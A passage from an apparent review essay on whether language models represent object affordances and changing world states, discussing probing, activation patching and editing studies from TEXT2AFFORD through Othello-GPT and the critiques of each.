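Later tests asked models questions about objects instead of measuring the probability of a word. In *TEXT2AFFORD*, Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) treat the actions an object allows as dependent on the sentence that mentions it. You can eat or roll an apple on a tree, for example, but not an apple logo. They took 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object mentioned in it. For each pair, three trained annotators judged whether a person could perform each of 15 actions on the object, such as grasping, throwing, sitting on or pouring from it. The models, which included ChatGPT and Llama 3, then answered similar questions with yes or no.

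Adak and colleagues report that the language models' accuracy stayed below 55%, while three people without the annotators' training were right about 88% of the time on a sample. These figures need a baseline for comparison. The average action applied to only 333 objects, so if every combination counts equally, a program that always answers "no" would be right most of the time. A model's low score could therefore come from a tendency to answer "yes" as well as from a lack of knowledge about objects.

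The annotators also disagreed about which actions an object allows. They agreed least about watching, sitting on and typing on things. Some asked whether "throw" applies to kittens, since a person could throw one. A model that accurately represents what is physically possible may still be marked wrong for answering that you can throw a kitten.

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, in *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning*, separated what an object allows from how it must be placed for the action to work. A glass can roll, for example, but only if it lies on its side. They wrote 94 questions about what objects allow, such as whether a solid block or a cardboard box can contain something, and 116 about placement, such as which way the handle points when a knife is standing in a glass. The 16 openly available models they tested often did better on the questions about what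 objects allow. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy attribute this to a bias towards objects' typical orientations, which texts and common image collections usually contain. Their result suggests that a model can learn what glasses are for without tracking whether a particular glass is in the right position.

In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models that accept images as well as text, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best, Gemini 2.0 Pro, answered 18% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% to 85% for people and about 6% for random guessing. The answers to some questions depend on the individual (a stroller seats an infant but not an adult). On these, no model exceeded 13%, while people scored at least 76%.

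Those figures exaggerate the difference. Most questions don't state how many of their options are correct, and a model that picks two of three correct options gets no credit. Wang and colleagues also had experts revise the questions until a model failed to answer them, but did nothing similar to make them hard for people. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models misjudge affordances in general. Newer models have replaced all 17.

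### Objects and the size of a body

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, looked for a pattern across many objects instead of scoring single answers. They showed 528 people pictures of objects and asked which objects afforded each of 14 actions, such as grasping or sitting. The analysis covered 24 objects, from small ones like an apple to an airplane. For each object, they listed the percentage of people who thought it afforded each action, so objects that afford similar actions have similar lists.

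Feng and colleagues sorted the objects into groups by size. The similarity between neighbouring groups was mostly above 0.45, but it fell to about zero between objects averaging 77 cm and those averaging 146 cm. This boundary is near the size of a human body. People mostly grasp, hold or throw things smaller than this and sit or stand on larger ones.

They tested whether body size was responsible by asking other people to imagine being as small as a cat or as large as an elephant. The boundary moved towards smaller objects in the cat group and seemed to move towards larger ones in the elephant group, though the evidence for the second shift was weaker (p = 0.07 to 0.10). Different people took part in each condition, and one of the study's reviewers noted that the groups might have differed beforehand.

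Feng and colleagues then gave language models the same task with words instead of pictures, running each model 20 times. Two versions of ChatGPT had a shallower dip in similarity than people did, at the same place. The dip was just significant for the version based on GPT-4 (p = 0.046) and not quite significant for the one based on GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). The older models BERT and GPT-2 had no reliable dip. Feng and colleagues concluded that a system without a body can derive the boundary from language alone.

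Another reviewer objected that texts about actions mostly describe what people typically do. If people write about grasping bottles and sitting on beds, a model that reproduces those statistics will have a boundary at human size, so the boundary would not be independent evidence about affordances. In their published reply, Feng and colleagues agreed that the result might simply reflect such statistics. They said they had included the models to find out whether the boundary could emerge from conceptual knowledge without bodily experience, not to prove that the boundary exists. They added a warning that the result doesn't show a human-like ability to represent affordances.

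The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the input-statistics account. The imagined bodies suggest a better test. Descriptions of ordinary human behaviour don't directly cover what a person the size of a cat could lift, so to move its boundary in the right way, a model would have to combine what it has learned about objects with the body in the question. If the boundary stayed at human size, the model would probably be repeating typical uses.

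### From answers to activations

All these tests of language models examine outputs, either answers or the probabilities of words. A model can give a wrong answer even though its activations distinguish workable from unworkable uses, and it can give a right one by association. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, examined the activations themselves. They studied whether models represent differences between four kinds of events:

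- probable: someone chills a drink using ice
- improbable: using snow
- impossible: using fire
- inconceivable: using yesterday

The improbable and impossible examples closely resemble Glenberg and Robertson's workable and unworkable uses. Chilling a drink with snow is unusual but would work, while chilling it with fire would not.

For each two categories, Lepori and colleagues took many pairs of sentences that differed only in the critical words, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They then averaged the differences:

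d = average of (activations for the improbable sentence − activations for the impossible one)

To classify a new pair, they calculated the dot product of d with each sentence's activations and counted the sentence with the larger result as the improbable one. Guessing would be right half the time. They also tested the directions on other datasets, including one with biological impossibilities such as being born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability, and sometimes much better. If GPT-3 was similar, its activations may have contained more information than its surprisal showed.

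The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models got larger, as training went on, and from earlier to later layers. Models separated inconceivable events from the rest first, and improbable events from impossible ones last. The distinction between improbable and impossible events, which matters most for unusual uses of objects, is therefore the hardest of those studied.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how people classify events. They fitted a simple statistical model to the share of people who called each event possible, and tested it on events they had left out of the fitting. The table gives some of their examples, with predictions based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

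| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Whether someone can clean a cloud is a question about an affordance, although Lepori and colleagues don't describe it that way. The activations evidently contain information that can't be read from the sentence's probability. It's less clear whether that information goes beyond word associations, since "clean" goes with "car" much more often than with "cloud". The study compared its directions with sentence probability, random vectors and the main directions of variation in the activations, but not with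 static word embeddings, which capture such associations.

Two of their tests limit what associations could explain. One compares "The teacher bought the laptop" with "The laptop bought the teacher". The words are the same, so averaged word vectors cannot separate the sentences. The other compares research funded by a traveler, which is improbable, with research funded by a microscope, which makes no sense even though microscopes are more closely related to research. The directions reliably told the sentences apart in both tests, while sentence probability was systematically wrong on the second. But a model could pass both tests by checking whether the buyer or funder is a living thing. Neither test involves a physically impossible use of an object, such as chilling a drink with fire, and the datasets that include impossible events had no comparable control for association.

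Preliminary evidence also suggests that the directions affect what a model writes. Lepori and colleagues added them to the activations of two small models while the models completed sentences. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fixed the car with a" with phrases such as "hammer and a screwdriver". Adding the direction for improbable events produced "rubber band" and "piece of wood", the one for impossible events produced "broken mirror", and the one for inconceivable events produced "smile". Results for other sentences were less clear. The unmodified model also assigned lower probabilities to the new continuations, decreasing as expected from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But the experiment compared adding the directions only with making no change, and a large enough random change might also make a model write strange things. Adding random vectors of the same sizes would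 test this.

A network can also learn to represent affordances by predicting how objects move. *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* describes one that learned to predict the paths of objects in a simulated world. Its internal representations distinguished affordances, including some it had not observed in training. Unlike a language model, which encounters the physical consequences of actions only in descriptions, this network had them in its training data.

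For objects in text, researchers could combine the experiments of 2000 and 2026. They could find the direction in a model's activations that separates improbable from impossible events, then apply it to new scenarios like Mike's, written so that static embeddings and simple word counts perform at chance. If the direction still separated the newspaper from the matchbook, association would be a much less plausible explanation. They could then change the scenario so that the newspaper is soaked, or Mike's face is as big as an elephant's, to test whether the activations reflect what this object allows this agent to do now or only what newspapers are usually good for. Intervening on the same direction should change which object the model chooses for Mike, not just how odd its sentences are.

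## Do models follow a world that changes, or does the probe do the work?

The contents of a chest can change from one sentence of a story to the next, unlike what people can do with a newspaper, which is much the same in every story. To track those contents, a model has to combine the opening description with everything that happens afterwards. In 2021, Li and colleagues used two kinds of text to test whether two early language models, BART and T5, do this.

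In Alchemy, the text lists the contents of seven beakers, as in "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. In TextWorld, which generates text adventure games, the text describes a room and then alternates between a player's commands and the game's replies. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BART and T5 to continue such texts. They examined the part of each model that processes the whole input at once, so the activations for the opening description can reflect instructions that come later. This is impossible in most current models.

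To predict what the second beaker held at the end, the linear probe started with the average of the model's activations for the words that introduced the beaker. The model also processed every possible answer, such as "the second beaker has 1 red", to produce a vector for each. The probe applied a linear transformation to this average and picked the answer whose vector had the largest dot product with the result. For TextWorld, a similar probe labelled each fact true, false or unknown, since the player may not have explored everything.

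| Method | Alchemy: one beaker right | Alchemy: all beakers right | TextWorld: one object or pair right | TextWorld: everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

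The best recovery of complete states was 53.8%, although a variant that read only the last mention of each object reached 58.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this result is modest for situations most people would find very simple.

Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They used two Alchemy texts that began with the same description. In one, the first beaker was then drained, and in the other, the second was. They took the activations from the first text and replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second text. No real text had produced this mixture, but if the activations encoded the final contents, it should represent both beakers as empty. With the mixed activations, T5's next instruction was compatible with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the unmixed activations.

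Kim and Schuster reanalysed these results in 2023 and found much weaker evidence that the model tracks changes. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers were in their original state. Many others were empty after an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker", where the answer can be inferred from the instruction alone. These easy cases made up 87.6% of the data, and the probe got 86.8% of them right. On the remaining 12.4%, it was right only 3.1% of the time.

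The edit has the same weakness, because the instruction behind the replacement activations always drained a beaker. It shows that the word "drain" affected the activations for the description, but not that they would encode the beaker's contents after a more complicated change. In TextWorld, guessing each fact's most common answer is right 88.5% of the time, counting only facts that vary. The probe's 96.9% is higher, but this baseline ignores the player's commands, and "close the chest" is a strong clue that the chest is closed. BART and T5 may still have tracked the beakers, since the failure on the hard cases came from one linear probe at the only place Li and colleagues looked.

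### Changing what the commands mean

A probe that scores high on hard cases might still be computing the state itself from a copy of the text stored in the activations. Restricting the probe to weighted sums of the activations doesn't always prevent this. If the activations stored only "3 red" for a beaker and "drain 1" for a later instruction, a linear probe could learn to subtract, because 3 − 1 is a weighted sum.

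Jin and Rinard (2024) call this explanation of a probe's success the syntactic record hypothesis and test it in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer from scratch on programs that steer a robot called Karel around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. The programs use five commands: move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 commands that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. The texts never included the grids produced partway through a program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

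As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard executed it one command at a time to obtain the missing grids. They trained probes to predict three facts about them from the model's activations: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They combined the three accuracies into one score:

score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

A linear probe scored 63.2%, and a small neural network with one hidden layer scored 79.1%. In the second half of training, the scores rose as the model wrote more correct programs. But probes had scored well much earlier, when the model could hardly write a correct program. At one point the model wrote pickMarker nine times regardless of the grids, and a probe can easily learn to interpret a single program.

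To separate the model's contribution from the probe's, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the commands mean. They reran each program under the new meanings and trained a new probe to predict the resulting grids from the same activations. In one version, turnLeft and turnRight swap meanings. In the other, every command gets a different meaning: move turns the robot left, turnRight moves it forward, turnLeft turns it right, putMarker turns it left and pickMarker turns it right.

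Here is a short program under each of the three meanings. The robot starts at (0, 0), facing north, with no obstacles nearby. Coordinates are in squares east and north.

| Command | Original meaning | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | (0, 1), north | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), west |
| turnRight | (0, 1), east | (0, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |
| move | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), south |
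| putMarker | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), east |

If the activations hold only a record of the grids and commands, the new probe should learn the new meaning about as well as the old probe learned the original, because both work from the same record. If the activations hold the robot's actual position, the new probe has to compute the altered position from it. That is fairly easy when left and right are swapped, because the altered path mirrors the real one unless an obstacle gets in the way.

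When all commands are reassigned, the real position doesn't determine the position under the new meanings. The program in the table and the program turnRight, move, turnLeft, move, turnRight both end at (1, 1) facing east under the original meanings. Under the reassigned ones, the program in the table ends at (−1, 0) facing east, and the other ends at (−1, 1) facing west. If the activations represent real positions, scores should therefore fall a little for the swap and further for the reassignment.

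| Probe | Original meaning | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes follow the predicted order. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations hold more than a record of the text. Control tasks could not have settled this, because giving each grid random labels would also destroy the structure that a probe needs to interpret such a record.

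The activations could still hold a record of the commands as well as the robot's position. Probes score fairly high on the reassigned commands even though the robot's real position doesn't determine the altered one, so some of that success must come from information about the commands or from guessing common positions. The most powerful probe also loses only 6.2 points from the reassignment, compared with 12.4 for the probe with one hidden layer, as you'd expect if a more powerful probe can do more of the interpreting itself.

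Part of the drop may also come from something other than the model's computation. Under the reassigned meaning, four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two under the original, so its direction is harder to compute from a record. The text also contains the "after" grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meaning, so even a plain record favours that meaning. Swapping left and right avoids the extra turns, but the drop is then only 1.7 to 5.9 points. The experiment is good evidence that the activations hold more than a record, but it doesn't show how much of the 79.1% comes from the model's computation. Because it changes the probe's targets and not the activations, it also doesn't show that the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command.

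### Right answers without step-by-step updating

A model could work out the current state without updating it after every event. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies this by fine-tuning small language models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 permutations, which are rearrangements of objects in a row. Each sequence rearranges three or five objects, and the model gives the resulting order after each rearrangement. Many other tracking problems can be translated into rearrangements of five objects, so the task is relevant to more than permutations.

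Step-by-step updating would apply one rearrangement per layer, and a model with 12 layers would run out of layers long before the hundredth. But it's also possible to combine neighbouring rearrangements first. For eight of them:

- layer 1 combines 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8
- layer 2 combines these into 1–4 and 5–8
- layer 3 combines these into 1–8

This gives the right answer because the rearrangements can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in sequence: ((a₁a₂)a₃)a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). The method, called an associative scan, needs about log₂(n) layers for n rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100. For rearrangements 5–8, the model stores their combined effect on any starting order, such as moving the first object to third place. It doesn't use the order of the objects after the fifth, sixth or seventh rearrangement to calculate their order after the eighth.

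Li, Guo and Andreas used patching to find out which method the models had learned. They ran each sequence twice, changing the first rearrangement the second time. During the second run, they restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some later one, and checked whether the original answer came back. In a scan, information about the first rearrangement spreads twice as far with each layer, so the stretch they have to restore should also double. The results matched this pattern. The length of sequence for which probes could decode the final order also grew roughly exponentially with depth. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step updating, but they caution that a matching pattern doesn't prove that a model implements a scan exactly.

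Some of the models combined the scan with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Turning ABC into BCA takes two swaps, so it is even. Three of the six possible orders of three objects are even, so knowing the parity of the final order rules out half of them. A model can find that parity just by counting the odd rearrangements, which takes the same few layers for a sequence of any length. A scan then finds the right order among the rest. Models that used parity generally did worse on long sequences. Whether a model learned this method depended more on its architecture and starting parameters than on its size.

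A scan and step-by-step updating give the same answers on sequences short enough for the model to handle, but they produce different activations. A researcher who looks for the state after every event may not find it in a model that reaches its answer without computing each of those states. The two methods can also fail on different inputs. The fine-tuned models were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length of those they were trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones.

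But a scan represents exactly what a series of actions does, which is a large part of what people mean by a world model, so it isn't a superficial statistic. Parity alone would be superficial, since with three objects it leaves three possible orders, and a guess among them is right only a third of the time. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models specifically to track permutations, and left open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

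*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) uses pairs of inputs that differ in one earlier step, to limit what a patch carries over besides the state. The difference changes one part of the state by a known amount, while the current token and everything after it stay the same. Other information in the activations may still change too, according to the paper.

### Looking up the answer when the question comes

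Tang and colleagues found that, for ordinary descriptions of boxes and objects, CodeLlama-13B does most of the computation needed to track the objects only when it is asked about a box. They trained probes on the model's internal representations at the last word of prompts such as "Box 1 contains the". For objects mentioned in the text, the probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%), but predicted which box each object was in with less than 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%). Earlier layers also didn't represent the box's earlier contents, which they would if each layer applied the next change.

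The model may still be able to answer a question about the other boxes, because a transformer can go back to the activations for any earlier word and doesn't need to gather the whole situation in one vector. The result is evidence only against the model having a complete, up-to-date description of the situation at that point in the text.

Tang and colleagues also found a case where a probe decoded information that the model apparently didn't use. After an instruction to remove a jar from Box 2, they could decode the removal both at the word "jar" and at the box number. Erasing this information at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number did not. That explains the shortcut mentioned earlier, which marks a removed object as gone from every box. Erasing the mark fixed 66% of CodeLlama-13B's mistakes on texts that remove an object from a box it isn't in, but only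 24% on texts where someone puts the object back, because the order of events also matters in those texts.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Patching the direction that decoded the state most accurately had a much smaller effect than patching the average difference between matched pairs of prompts, so the best direction for decoding is evidently not always the most effective one to patch.

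Simple lookup can often produce the right answer in such texts. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, patched GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, as it completed texts about objects in boxes. The components that mattered most retrieved the destination from the last instruction to move the object, such as the "A" in "Move the watch into Box A". This gives the right answer whenever the text names each object as it moves, and it requires no record of where the object was before.

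The best recent scores raise the same question. Drożdż and Heilbron gave language models and 48 people short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between containers. People's accuracy at naming an object's final location fell from 87% in the simplest stories to 65% in the hardest they were given. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect throughout. A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters reached the human level on an easier test, which compared the probabilities it assigned to two continuations. Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd objects, such as a volcano in a basket, changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

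This rules out explanations based on which objects usually go in which containers, but models could still be looking up the answer in the text. In every example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is the container after "to" or "into" in the last sentence that moves the object. This rule works just as well for invented words. Their study measured only outputs, and they say it cannot identify the procedure that produced them.

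Kim and Schuster devised a harder test in 2023. They added the instruction "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which doesn't name the objects, so a model has to track the box's current contents. GPT-3.5 did better than a strong random baseline, but its advantage shrank rapidly as the number of changes grew. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and running the test on current models would be more informative than another near-perfect score on stories that name every object as it moves.

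### Long sequences

Newer models can track a changing state for longer, particularly when they write out their reasoning. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could do three tracking tasks, while older models started well but often failed after several steps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models and found that accuracy without tools dropped below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. On a permutation task, accuracy was 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when models also used tools. Fine-tuning on worked solutions of optimal length added less than 3 percentage points, which they take as support for a limit in the architecture.

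Agents have similar trouble in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests them on long data analyses in which later requests build on earlier results. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. The agents were better at building an analysis than at revising it, trying a temporary change, or going back to an earlier version.

Such failures can come from applying the wrong command rather than from updating the state incorrectly. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examines a model trained to predict how a program's state changes as it runs. On sequences of rearrangements of five objects, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most of the failures began when the model wrote down a wrong command, such as swapping the wrong pair, which made every later state wrong. When the researchers supplied the correct commands, the model was still 90%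 accurate after 128 steps, far beyond the 19 to 31 steps that Guo and colleagues found, so a limit in the architecture can't be the whole explanation. This model repeatedly writes out the complete state, so each update is a short step from something already in the text. The step-by-step updating can therefore be read without a probe.

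## Do models trained on game moves represent the board?

The written record of a board game usually lists the moves but not the state of the board, which a reader has to work out from the moves. This takes some effort in Othello, because one move can change many squares.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on E4 and D5. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens with E3, for example, the white disc on E4 lies between E3 and E5, so it turns black. A player with no legal move passes.

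A legal move is a clear example of an affordance, because it depends on both the situation and the agent. On the opening board, Black can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. If it were White's turn instead, White could play only C4, D3, E6 or F5. The rules settle every case, so a short program can list the legal moves for any position, whereas annotators could disagree about whether "throw" applies to a kitten. The example is narrow, though, because legality doesn't depend on an agent's size or strength, and an illegal move is only forbidden, not physically impossible.

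### Editing one disc

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence such as "E3 D3 C5", with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. The training data didn't include the rules or the board, or indicate that the squares form a grid. On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another one without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

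They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so they couldn't work out the board from just any record of the moves. Still, the trained model might have stored the moves in a form that made the board easier to work out, without representing the board itself. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the result did not impress her at the time for this reason.

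The edits were better evidence. Li and colleagues gave the model part of a game and adjusted its activations at the last move until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They repeated this in one layer after another, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. If the model uses the board, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the edited one. For example, after Black opens with E3:

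| Disc on D4 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black (the real board) | D3, F3, F5 |
| White (the edited board) | F2, F3, F4, F5, F6 |

To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board and took that many of the model's top predictions. They then added the number of illegal moves predicted to the number of legal moves missed, so each wrong prediction counted as two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, or about one wrong prediction in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 edited boards, which no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are a more convincing test because the model could not have learned which moves follow them from any training game.

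Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares a prediction depended on. In the model trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In a model trained on human championship games, many other squares mattered too. That makes sense because predicting an expert's move requires information about which moves are good, not only which are legal.

### Mine and yours

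The linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues labelled the discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the black and white labels.

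The reason is arithmetic. Let *owner* be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *turn* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = owner × turn

where +1 is black and −1 is white. If the activations store the owner and the turn as separate numbers, a linear probe can't combine them into the colour, just as it couldn't tell from two separate locations whether you and the key were in the same box.

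With the right labels, editing the board also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the activations in each layer:

x′ = x + α · d

Here x is the original activation vector, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets the strength. For changes of colour, this intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as much as the more complicated method had. Mitchell writes that this result made her rethink her position, and that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

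Once you know whose turn it is, "mine" and "yours" contain as much information as "black" and "white", so the encoding isn't evidence that the model drops any part of the state. The encoding suits the task well because the same rule works for both players. A move is legal if it starts a line of "yours" that ends in "mine".

But part of the board can be predicted without working out any flips. A square is empty if its token hasn't appeared yet, and Nanda and colleagues could read whether a square was empty with 98.9% accuracy once the first layer had mixed in information from earlier moves. Discs also often still belong to the player who placed them. Garg therefore calculated baseline accuracies from increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which simulate flips. Always guessing "empty" would be right 46% of the time.

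| Source of the prediction | Accuracy: black, white or empty | Accuracy: mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also how recent and how close the last moves were | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who placed a disc there, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The ceiling is exactly 1 here because the moves determine the board. The linear probe for black and white scores below the richest floor, a summary of the moves, with a U of −0.30. That score alone would not show that the model had worked out the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92% of the headroom above the same floor, so its success depends on the flips. The two probes read neighbouring layers of the same model, so a probe can score below the floor because the researcher chose the wrong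 labels, even if the model has the information.

Garg's probe with a hidden layer recovers only 45% of the headroom for black and white, but Garg trained it on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. A probe as accurate as theirs, at about 98%, would recover around 90% of the headroom.

Towards the end of a game, the model seems to rely less on the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Some moves can be identified without knowing every square, but the results were similar when the researchers allowed the probes some errors. They suggest that late in the game, when most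 empty squares are legal moves, the model can use simpler clues. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it apparently uses both.

### One rule or a thousand?

These experiments show that the model computes a board and uses it, but not how it computes the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked at individual neurons and concluded that the model probably combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and the model corrects the mistake only in later layers. Across many positions, the probability that a square was "yours" went up and down from layer to layer,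 as you'd expect if the model were adding up many fallible rules.

Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty G1 next to a diagonal of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. For 75% of the 1,036 such patterns on the board, Lin and colleagues found a neuron somewhere in three of the later layers that almost perfectly detected a group of patterns including that one. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers called the work an interim report and could not rule out that the model also has a single compact method.

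Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity through a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

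Singh and colleagues also tested single patterns. A move to H3, for example, might be legal because of a diagonal in one position and a row in another. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different one did. Outside the squares near the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the matching pattern and 8% of those with a different one. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but the move remained fairly probable in most positions. The researchers infer that the model has other mechanisms they have not found.

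Mitchell takes the local rules as evidence against an abstract world model. She accepts that the board encoding influences the model's predictions, but argues that a collection of special cases is neither compact nor easy to adapt, for instance to a 10-by-10 board. The 10-by-10 test would be unfair, since the model has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail however it computed the board. Her broader worry is reasonable, because rules that are only usually right will sometimes all be wrong at once. Lin and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's rare illegal moves come from such cases.

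Readers of the post objected that a good method might look like this anyway. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs on a processor as a long series of local checks. A transformer runs such checks in parallel, so the order that would reveal the program is lost. Another noted that the model can't build each new board from the last finished one, because the finished board exists only in a late layer, and the earlier layers that compute the next board can't read from it. They have to work from partly computed boards.

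The objection is partly convincing because the 1,036 patterns are all copies of one rule: an empty square, then one or more opposing discs in a straight line, then a disc of one's own. There is one pattern for each ordered pair of squares on the same line with at least one square between them. A network that must check every square at once needs many copies of this rule, and a list of the copies looks much more complicated than the rule. The objection is less convincing for the A4 neuron, whose rule isn't a copy of any rule of Othello and is sometimes wrong.

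Local rules are therefore compatible with a board representation. They concern how the model computes the board, and the edits show that the computed board affects the predictions. Singh and colleagues' rules even presuppose a board representation, because their conditions are about which discs are "mine" and "yours", and trees that took the model's internal board as input worked about as well as trees that took the real one. But the local rules are evidence against assuming that a model with an accurate board must have learned the game's rules in a form that would carry over to unfamiliar cases.

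### The same board after different openings

If a model's predictions depend only on the board, the moves that led to it shouldn't matter. The openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board with White to move, so the same continuations are legal after both. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only a model's outputs.

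"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that checking whether a model's next move is legal is too easy a test of whether it represents the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. Telling two boards apart may require looking many moves ahead. This is also true of Othello, where boards with the same legal moves now can allow different ones later. Research from 2025 suggests that models do partly group boards by their legal next moves.

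The test has two parts:

- **Compression:** Take two move sequences that lead to the same board. Sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one of them, meaning that it gives every move a probability above 1%. The model passes if it also accepts them all after the other sequence.
- **Distinction:** Take two sequences that lead to different boards, and find continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that it makes.

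Vafa and colleagues applied this to the two models Li and colleagues had trained. They also had each model play games in which they replaced some of its moves with random legal ones.

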